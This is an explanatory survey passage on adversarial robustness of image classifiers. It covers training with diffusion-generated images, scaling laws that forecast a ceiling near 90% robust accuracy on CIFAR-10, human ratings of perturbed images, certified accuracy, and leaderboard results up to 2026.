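By 2020, a network with 267 million parameters had reached 65.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with additional real images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but only 57.1% without them. The collection's creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) replaced the web images with the output of generative models, which learn to produce new images that resemble a given set. They trained these models only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

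### The procedure

Diffusion models have been the most useful generators. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image appears. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used this procedure:

1. Train a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images.
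2. Generate a million or more new images.
3. Label each new image with the ordinary classifier.
4. Adversarially train a new network on a mixture of real and generated images.

For real images $x$ with labels $y$ and generated images $u$ with guessed labels $s(u)$, the last step minimizes

$$\alpha\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+z,y)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\;\mathbb E_{u}\max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;u+z,s(u)),$$

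where $\alpha$ is the share of real images in each training batch.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model called EDM. It can generate an image of a requested class, so the requested class serves as the label. To obtain a million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% on which an ordinary classifier was most confident. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated.

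They counted 50,000 images as one epoch, for example 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so an epoch took no longer than before. At the speeds they report, generating 50 million images takes four to five days on four graphics processors, and adversarially training their largest network takes about two weeks on eight.

### The choices that matter

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images while keeping the network (36 million parameters) and the length of training (400 epochs) fixed. These are the robust accuracies at the best stopping point and at the end of training:

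| Generated images | Best stopping point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The first million images added nine points, and the next 49 million added about one.

The best share of real images in training depends on the generator. It was 80% with very blurry generated images, but about 30% with diffusion images, or 20% with more than a million of them. Gowal and colleagues found that training on a million generated images alone beat training on the 50,000 real images alone, by 58.4% to 54.4%.

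The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Wang and colleagues varied the FID by changing the number of denoising steps. Increasing the steps from five to 20 lowered the FID from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%. Even the five-step images gave higher robust accuracy than training without generated images.

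FID is less reliable for comparing different types of generators. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a million images from each of seven generators, without real images. StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, had a slightly better FID than the diffusion model DDPM (2.9 against 3.2), but training on its images gave a robust accuracy of 45.0% on real test images, compared with 53.1% for DDPM. A low FID does not guarantee useful images, since a generator that only copied its training images would have an almost perfect FID but provide no new training data.

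Sehwag and colleagues proved a bound that suggests a better measure. Suppose each generated image is paired with a real image of the same class, and the average distance between partners is $w$. If two partners are a distance $d$ apart and a classifier makes a mistake at distance $r$ from the generated image, that mistake is at most $r + d$ from the real image. The average distance to the nearest mistake therefore differs by at most $w$ between generated and real images.

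Since $w$ is hard to compute, they trained networks to distinguish generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbed both. Without an attacker, a network could recognise DDPM images with 98% accuracy, but even very small perturbations made this almost impossible. They scored each generator by how quickly this accuracy fell as the perturbation radius grew, and the scores ranked all seven generators correctly.

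Generated images can improve robustness even when many of their labels are wrong. Gowal and colleagues replaced their labelling classifier, which was 95.7% accurate, with one that was 74.5% accurate. The robust accuracy of the 36-million-parameter network fell from 60.7% to 58.2%, still well above the 54.4% it reached without generated images. Wang and colleagues gained about one point by generating images for a given class instead of labelling them afterwards, though these images also had a slightly better FID.

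### Results from 2021 to 2023

The table gives each group's highest robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 and the same network's ordinary accuracy. None of these networks used additional real images.

| | Parameters | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network, no generated images | 267 million | 85.3% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
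| Rebuffi and colleagues | 267 million | 88.5% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 34.6% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 46 million | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 31.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% | 60.5% | 33.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |

For CIFAR-10, Rebuffi and colleagues used 1 million generated images, Sehwag and colleagues 10 million, Gowal and colleagues 100 million, and Wang and colleagues 50 million. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for their record of 73.7%.

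Certified accuracy also rose, so weak attacks do not explain the improvement. For perturbations of up to 2/255, Sehwag and colleagues reached 66.2% with 10 million generated images, compared with 63.8% for Carmon and colleagues, who used 500,000 real images.

However, between the 2020 network and that of Wang and colleagues, ordinary error on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half, from about 15% to 7%, while robust error fell by only about a third, from 43% to 29%. On CIFAR-100, the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy grew slightly, from 31 to 33 points. Generated images improved adversarially trained networks in general but did not specifically remove the extra difficulty of robustness.

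### Images, training time and network size

The experiments of Wang and colleagues make it possible to separate the causes of the improvement on CIFAR-10:

| Generated images | Parameters | Epochs | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 million | 400 | 85% | 54.4% |
| 50 million | 36 million | 400 | 91% | 64.5% |
| 50 million | 36 million | 1,600 | 92% | 67.2% |
| 50 million | 267 million | 2,000 | 93% | 70.7% |

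Of the 16 points, about ten came from the generated images, fewer than three from longer training with larger batches, and three and a half from the larger network, which also trained slightly longer.

Longer training helps only when generated images are used. Without them, doubling the training time from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. With 20 million generated images, the same doubling raised it from 63.7% to 65.7%. The benefit of a larger network depends less on generated images. In the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, the same increase in size raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points without them.

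Generated images can also compensate for a small network. Gowal and colleagues trained a network of about 11 million parameters with 100 million generated images. It reached 58.5% robust accuracy, more than the 267-million-parameter network of 2020 had reached without generated images.

A better image generator accounts for some of the progress after 2021. Rebuffi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each trained a 36-million-parameter network for 800 epochs with a million generated images. Robust accuracy was 60.7% with the DDPM images used by Rebuffi and colleagues and 64.0% with the EDM images used by Wang and colleagues, although a few training details also differed.

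### Where the benefit comes from

A generator trained on the 50,000 images cannot add information about cats or trucks that those images do not contain. In the Gaussian model, this would make generated data useless. A generator that fits a Gaussian to a few samples produces images centred on their average, so averaging a billion generated images only reproduces the classifier already obtained from the samples.

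The result changes if the generator has a correct assumption built in. Suppose that the template in the Gaussian model is constant within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and that the generator is designed to use this. Averaging the noise over the 16 pixels of each block is then equivalent to having 16 times as many samples. From a single sample, the generator would produce images centred on an estimate of the template that gives a robust error of about 1%, compared with 99% for plain averaging. The generated images help because they reflect the block structure, which plain averaging does not use, even though they contain no new data.

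*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) developed a theory of this kind for linear models. It divided the excess robust error into a part due to wrongly guessed labels and a part due to unrealistic images. In ordinary regression, generated data bring no improvement, because a model trained on unlimited inputs labelled by an earlier model reproduces that model, including its errors.

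Robust regression differs because its solution depends on how the inputs are distributed. If $\theta_0$ holds the best ordinary weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of Gaussian inputs, the best robust weights are

$$\theta_\varepsilon=\big(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some positive number $\lambda_\varepsilon$ that depends on the radius. The formula shrinks the weights most in directions where the inputs vary little, since a small perturbation there can outweigh the natural variation. A robust learner therefore needs to know $\Sigma$, which it can estimate without labels.

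A generator can supply a better estimate of $\Sigma$ than the raw data do. In one example, coordinates that are far apart are almost uncorrelated, and the generator uses an estimator designed for such data. With unlimited generated data, the error from the generator becomes negligible compared with the error from labeling. There is no simple way to use this knowledge of the correlations in plain adversarial training. The error from labeling also shrinks relative to the error of plain adversarial training as the attack gets stronger, which fits the small effect of wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

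Sehwag and colleagues' experiments agree with the predicted contrast between ordinary and robust training. Networks trained only on a million DDPM images reached an ordinary accuracy of 94.8% with ordinary training, no better than networks usually achieve with the real images. With adversarial training, they reached a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for networks trained on the real images.

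The theory covers only linear and logistic regression with Euclidean attacks. Its main theorem also assumes that the generator is independent of the training images, which is not true in the CIFAR-10 experiments, though the covariance example drops this assumption. Xing later analysed the method for two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*. It remains unclear which of a diffusion model's built-in assumptions account for the gain in robustness on photographs.

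### Less overfitting, denser coverage

Another explanation is that generated images prevent robust overfitting. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy without generated images fell by nine points between its peak and the end of training. With 500,000 generated images, the decline disappeared. The network has much less opportunity to memorize generated images than real ones. In the run that reached 70.7%, it trained on each generated image fewer than two times on average and on each real image about 400 times.

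Preventing the decline in robust accuracy cannot explain the whole benefit, because early stopping also prevents it and reaches only 54.4%. The other nine or ten points come from a higher peak. Part of that rise may come from weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging helps more when robust accuracy does not decline, since it then combines many good networks instead of a mix of good and overfitted ones.

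Rebuffi and colleagues also suggested that generated images fill the space between the training images. Common augmentations, such as blending two training images, stay too close to the originals to do this. Gowal and colleagues tested the idea by finding the nearest neighbours of 10,000 images from each source among training images, test images and other images from the same source. For an ideal generator, about a third of the nearest neighbours would come from each of these groups. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a 36-million-parameter network trained with a million images from that source, compared with 54.4% without them.

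| Source | FID | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.7% |

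The generators whose images mix best with real images improve robustness most, and StyleGAN2 does worse than DDPM on this measure too, despite its better FID. DDPM's images are as close to test images as to training images, so the model is not just copying its training data. However, the comparison covers only five generators, and Gowal and colleagues warn that distances between image features are an inaccurate measure.

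A network trained only on BigGAN images, which cover the real data poorly, had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images but 43% on CIFAR-10 test images. The generated classes were so uniform that they were easy to classify robustly, and what the network learned did not carry over to real images.

The Gaussian images are mostly coloured blurs, yet they add about one point. Gowal and colleagues proved that, for a network of unlimited capacity, the generator need not match the real distribution as long as it sometimes produces images in every region where real ones occur, the labels on realistic images are correct, and it does not produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier. Real networks, however, have limited capacity and use part of it to fit unrealistic images.

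In one test, researchers treated BigGAN images as the real data and trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images. When the BigGAN images covered all ten classes, the largest network was 17 points more robust than the smallest.

The small benefit of the blurs is also relevant to the earlier finding that data points made with Gaussian noise help almost as much as real unlabelled images. If smoothing the classifier were the main effect, the blurs should have come closer to the six-point gain from DDPM images.

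These explanations are compatible because better coverage and less overfitting explain how the images help the classifier, while the generator's built-in assumptions explain how it can produce such images from the same data.

### Whether too few images cause the gap

Lower bounds on sample complexity apply to every procedure that starts from the same images, including one that trains a generator on them. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are therefore enough to reach at least 70.7% robust accuracy. The 57.1% reached in 2020 was due to how researchers used the images, not to a lack of information in them.

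This changes the interpretation of the earlier success with real unlabelled images. Rebuffi and colleagues compared 500,000 images from Tiny Images with a million DDPM images as extra training data for the 36-million-parameter network. Robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 63.1% with the real images and to 60.7% with the generated ones, so almost three quarters of the gain was possible without any new information. EDM images later did slightly better than the real ones. The web images were only roughly filtered and had guessed labels, so the comparison is little guide to what half a million well-chosen, correctly labelled photographs could do.

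More real data can still make a large difference, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues on TinyImageNet suggests. This dataset has 100,000 training images from 200 ImageNet classes. Without generated images, robust accuracy was 21.6% and ordinary accuracy was 51.6%. Adding images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy to 23.4%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.3% and ordinary accuracy reached 65.2%. A lack of samples may therefore still be part of the problem, especially for datasets with few images per class.

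### Where generated images help little

Generated images have helped least on ImageNet. Sehwag and colleagues used a small network and 400,000 generated images at reduced resolution, and robust accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 28.4%. Gowal and colleagues used 5 million images at a radius of 4/255:

| Network | Epochs | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 42.6% | 42.8% |
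| ResNet-152 | 100 | 40.0% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 44.4% | 45.3% |

They attribute the lack of a significant gain for ResNet-50 to its limited capacity, since the larger ResNet-152 did benefit. But ResNet-152's gain shrank from 2.3 points to 0.9 when training lasted twice as long, so the generated images may partly have just sped up learning. ImageNet also has about 25 times as many real training images as CIFAR-10, and the experiment added only about four generated images per real image, compared with at least 20 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

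An unsuitable generator can reduce robustness. When Sehwag and colleagues added StyleGAN images to CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.0%, but robust accuracy fell from 53.1% to 52.5%. Gowal and colleagues gained 3.7 points from StyleGAN2 images. The difference may be because they adjusted the share of real images for each generator, whereas Sehwag and colleagues used a weighting they had chosen for DDPM images.

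Training with generated images has occasionally been accompanied by a drop in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Gowal and colleagues' largest network was 3.5 points more robust than the 2020 network of the same size, but 0.4 points lower in ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues later improved both with the same architecture, so using generated images need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

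## Scaling laws for robust accuracy and where they level off, 2024–2026

By 2023, generated images, larger networks and longer training had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.7%. To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. The formula implies that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%.

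### The formula and the runs behind it

They trained eight WideResNets, a common family of image networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each run used 5 million to 100 million generated images and no real ones, and the network saw almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.5 (very blurry) to 1.65. They measured the loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step attack, which typically gives robust accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

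For $N$ parameters, $D$ images and an FID of $F$, their main formula is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Doubling the number of parameters reduces the $N$ term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images does the same for the $D$ term. The last term is the loss that remains however large the network and the training set become, and better images reduce it.

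The team fitted most of the constants to 40 runs with the best generator, then used three other sets of images to fit the effect of FID. The formula also predicted the loss accurately on two sets that they had left out of the fit. A straight line converts loss to robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L .$$

Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. To find the best way to divide a given amount of computation between network size and images, Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that any run had reached at each amount. The best division depends on the generator:

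| Generator | FID | Parameters grow with computation to the power | Images grow with computation to the power | Best use of ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 denoising steps | 35.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the images |
| PFGM++, 18 steps | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 3.6 times the parameters, 2.7 times the images |

When the training images are poor, adding more of them helps little, so most of the additional computation should go into a larger network. When the images are good, network size and the amount of data should grow at similar rates, with fitted exponents of 0.48 and 0.52. By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large for the amount of data it trained on. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, and it takes less computation to run after training.

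The team's best network has 366 million parameters. It was trained on about 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the real CIFAR-10 images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% ordinary accuracy. The formula also gives 73.7% for a network and dataset of this size, although for the slightly weaker attack. This run took about six times as much computation as the largest run used to fit the formula, so the formula passed a modest test of extrapolation.

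### The cost of going further

From that point, doubling either the parameters or the images would add less than one percentage point. Halving the part of the loss that scaling can still remove would take about 370 times as much computation. The published constants imply roughly these requirements:

| Robust accuracy | Operations with the best generator (FID 1.65) | Operations with perfect images (FID 0) |
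|---|---|---|
| 75% | $5\times10^{21}$ | $2\times10^{20}$ |
| 80% | $7\times10^{24}$ | $6\times10^{21}$ |
| 85% | Out of reach | $3\times10^{24}$ |
| 88% | Out of reach | $10^{28}$ |

The best network used about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations. The constants have only two or three significant digits, so the entries closest to the ceiling could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, better images would evidently save far more computation than better hardware is likely to add. Perfect images would reduce the computation needed for 80% robust accuracy about a thousandfold.

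Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on the perturbed images would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That much computation would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Under the formula, it would be used to train a network with trillions of parameters on tens of trillions of images. Adversarial training requires about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training, mainly because the trainer runs a ten-step attack on every batch of images, but eliminating that overhead would still leave about $10^{29}$ operations.

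The estimate extrapolates to a run with 700 million times the computation of the best network and four billion times that of the largest run in the fit, so small errors in the exponents would change it by orders of magnitude. Even so, it shows that the methods of 2024 cannot reach human performance by scaling alone on any realistic budget.

### How firm the ceiling is

The ceiling of 90% comes from setting the FID to zero and letting $N$ and $D$ grow without limit. The loss is then 0.48, which the straight line converts to 89.8%.

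The 90% figure assumes perfect images, meaning an FID of zero. With the best generator in the study, the same formula levels off at about 84%. The other six points are extrapolation, since no set of images had an FID below 1.65. Copying the training images would also give an FID close to zero, so a zero FID is not equivalent to an endless supply of new photographs.

The choice of formula matters less. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, in which poor images limit the value of additional data sooner. Its floor for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy to about 87%.

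The conversion from loss to accuracy is more doubtful. The line fits networks with robust accuracies below 75% very well, but it cannot hold everywhere, since it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. The networks were also trained with label smoothing, which trains a network never to be completely certain of a label. Such a network has some loss even if all its predictions are correct, so a floor in the loss does not prove a floor in the error.

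Finally, the constants describe one family of networks trained with one method. A different architecture could have a lower floor or gain more from each doubling. The ceiling is therefore a forecast for that setup, and it is much weaker evidence of a general limit than a theorem about all classifiers would be.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues found independent support for a limit near 90% by examining the images their best network got wrong. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified these perturbed images without a time limit and got about 64% right on average. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, got 44% right. If the team members also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.5%.

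Some of the perturbed images had become ambiguous, and others looked to people like a different object. In one, people mistook a perturbed horse for a dog. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognized the labelled class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network.

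Given these results, a robust accuracy of 100% would require a classifier to answer "horse" for a picture in which people see a dog. Such a classifier is mathematically possible, because the perturbed horse differs from the original by at most 0.031 per pixel and, by the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, is at least 0.189 from every dog in the training set. But the classifier's answers would contradict what people see, so for these images the benchmark no longer measures the kind of robustness that people have. If robust error were defined by the true label of the perturbed image instead of the original label, "dog" would arguably be the right answer.

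Without the invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so bad labels lower the maximum achievable accuracy but explain little of the gap.

The human figure of 90.5% is uncertain. The three raters misread more than a tenth of the same images without perturbations, which suggests that three or four of the missing 9.5 points have little to do with the attack. The figure may also overstate human robustness to direct attack, because AutoAttack designed the perturbations to fool a network. An attacker who could optimize against human vision might do more damage, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. The study was also small, and the raters knew the project. The close agreement between the human figure and the scaling law's 89.8% could easily be a coincidence.

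The proportion of invalid images could also grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which perturbations made for robust networks fooled people more easily than those made for ordinary ones. In at least one case, the ten-step attack used in training produced an image that people could take for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training may therefore train networks on some wrong labels, although nobody has measured how many.

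### Other estimates of irreducible error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derived a much lower limit on certified robust accuracy from the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can reach. The Bayes error is above zero whenever the same image could belong to more than one class. For example, a blurred photograph of an animal's back might show either a cat or a dog.

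Requiring robustness magnifies the effect of such overlaps. Suppose a single number describes each image, with cats spread evenly between 0 and 1.1 and dogs spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.1. The classes overlap only between 1.0 and 1.1, and the best classifier has an error rate of 4.5%. If an attacker can move each image by 0.1, all images within 0.1 of the classifier's threshold become vulnerable, and the lowest possible robust error rate is 13.6%.

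Zhang and Sun calculated that certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct and provably robust, cannot exceed 67.5% on CIFAR-10. The best result of certified training in 2023 was 62.8%, so they concluded that little room for improvement remains.

This limit is hard to reconcile with the AutoAttack results. It does not depend on how the classifier is trained or certified, so it should also apply to true robust accuracy, and the limit falls as the radius grows. If it held at any radius up to 8/255, AutoAttack would have to be missing successful perturbations for at least 6% of the test images with the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. That is possible, because attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy. A more likely weakness is the estimate of class overlap, which requires assumptions about images that nobody has collected. In the dataset itself, the classes do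 not overlap even when an attacker moves each image by 8/255.

The available estimates of the highest possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differ widely:

| Estimate | Basis | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues | Concentration of the images | 93.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Human answers on perturbed images | 90.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Scaling law with perfect images | 87% to 90% |
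| Bartoldson and colleagues | Scaling law with the best generator | 84% |
| Zhang and Evans | Concentration, with errors on ambiguous images | 82% |
| Zhang and Sun | Overlap between classes | 67.5% |

None of these is a proven limit for photographs, and those based on concentration would rise if a better classifier had a lower ordinary error than they assume.

### Certified accuracy as the training set grows

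Bartoldson and colleagues varied the number of generated images, but every generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert varied the number of real images in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They measured certified accuracy against Euclidean perturbations of radius 36/255, or about 0.14, which is much weaker than the usual per-pixel attack.

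Most of their networks were 1-Lipschitz by design, because no layer could increase the distance between two inputs. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, no perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction. Checking this requires only one run of the network.

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, giving smaller subsets proportionally more epochs to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five points, up to about 62% with all 50,000 images. Results on CIFAR-100 and MNIST fit earlier and later stages of the same pattern. Accuracy starts near chance and rises slowly on CIFAR-100 with few images, and it flattens as it approaches 100% on MNIST.

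More computation on the same images helped much less, and the benefit shrank as training continued. A simple fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did far worse on test images, so network capacity was not the obstacle either. Prach and Lampert also trained one architecture with two versions of the same loss. One version gave an ordinary accuracy of 93.2% and a certified accuracy of zero, and the other gave an ordinary accuracy of 76.8% and a certified accuracy of 61.7%. The architecture could therefore learn either task well, but they found no setting that did well on both.

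Adding up to a million generated images raised certified accuracy further, but the gains eventually diminished for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. The best network cited, from another group, reached 78.1% with a million generated images and a carefully designed training procedure. At five points per doubling, 1.05 million real images would give about 84%. The shortfall may come partly from the quality of the generated images and partly from the natural flattening of the curve. For randomized smoothing, estimated robust accuracy kept growing well as more images were added.

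Prach and Lampert also looked for the reason that robust learning needs so much data. They divided the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on selected components:

| Components kept | Share of total variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
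| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy using directions that contain only 2% of the variation. An attacker can overwrite such faint signals, so a robust network has to rely on the stronger components, which are harder to generalize from. The two accuracy columns come from different types of network, so the comparison is approximate.

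These faint but informative directions resemble the fragile coordinate in the theoretical constructions. Prach and Lampert proved a version of the hidden-table result in which, with just 23 coordinates, every learner given 50,000 examples has robust accuracy below 51% on average over the possible tables. CIFAR-10 is much less extreme because its stronger components allow some generalization.

They suggest that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size because additional images bring the nearest training example closer to each test image. If the data have an effective dimension $k$, that distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/k}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. This is roughly linear in $\log n$ when $\log n$ is well below $k$. They estimate $k$ at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so halving the distance would take about 270 million ($2^{28}$) times as many images. Bringing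 the nearest neighbour to within a Euclidean distance of about 1 would take at least $10^{31}$ images. This number is not a limit for neural networks, which already do much better than a nearest-neighbour rule.

### Large models and attacks without gradients

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 ordinary, publicly available models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. These results might seem to show that model size matters more than data.

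Larger models usually train on more data, so separate fits for size and data mix the two effects. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data fell to 0.5 points, while the effect of size was still 12.5 points. Data quality also seemed to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not beat it.

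Unlike AutoAttack, these attacks are all black-box, meaning that the attacker does not use the model's parameters or gradients, and no radius limits their size. They include colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, blurred or noisy images and changes of artistic style. They test how well a model copes with visible changes that were not optimized against it. Experiments by Carmon and colleagues showed that ordinary training can improve this ability while leaving a model unprotected against a small, targeted perturbation. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

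### The best results on CIFAR-10

The highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 as of December 2026 appears to be 75.28%, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists this result as the top entry on RobustBench. The network has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one, but adds a modification from *MeanSparse* (2024) that is applied after training and requires no retraining. Before each activation function, the modification replaces values close to their channel's average over the training set with that average, so small variations around it can no longer carry a perturbation forward.

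The modification added about 1.6 points to the original network's 73.7%. According to the scaling law, the same gain would otherwise have taken about four times as much training computation. This suggests that the forecast describes one design and that changes in architecture can beat it. However, the gain may be overstated, because replacing values with a constant removes the gradients that most attacks follow. AutoAttack includes one attack that works without gradients, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

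The leaderboard is incomplete. Bunzel found no model on it from after 2024, and its best ImageNet entry has a robust accuracy of 62.1%, well below the 71.0% that a billion-parameter network had reached by 2024. A better CIFAR-10 network could therefore exist without being listed.

Kai Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a higher figure under a different test. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer's behaviour can change abruptly after a tiny change to the input, which makes standard gradient attacks unreliable, so Wang attacked smoother substitutes for the network and added an attack that doesn't use gradients. The 76.4% figure is not directly comparable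 with the leaderboard, and a better attack on the new layer could lower it.

Another approach, diffusion purification, uses a diffusion model to remove the perturbation before an ordinary network classifies the image. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the robustness of these defences collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly and accounts for the randomness in the purification (as recounted in *AUTO-ART*, Talluri, 2026).
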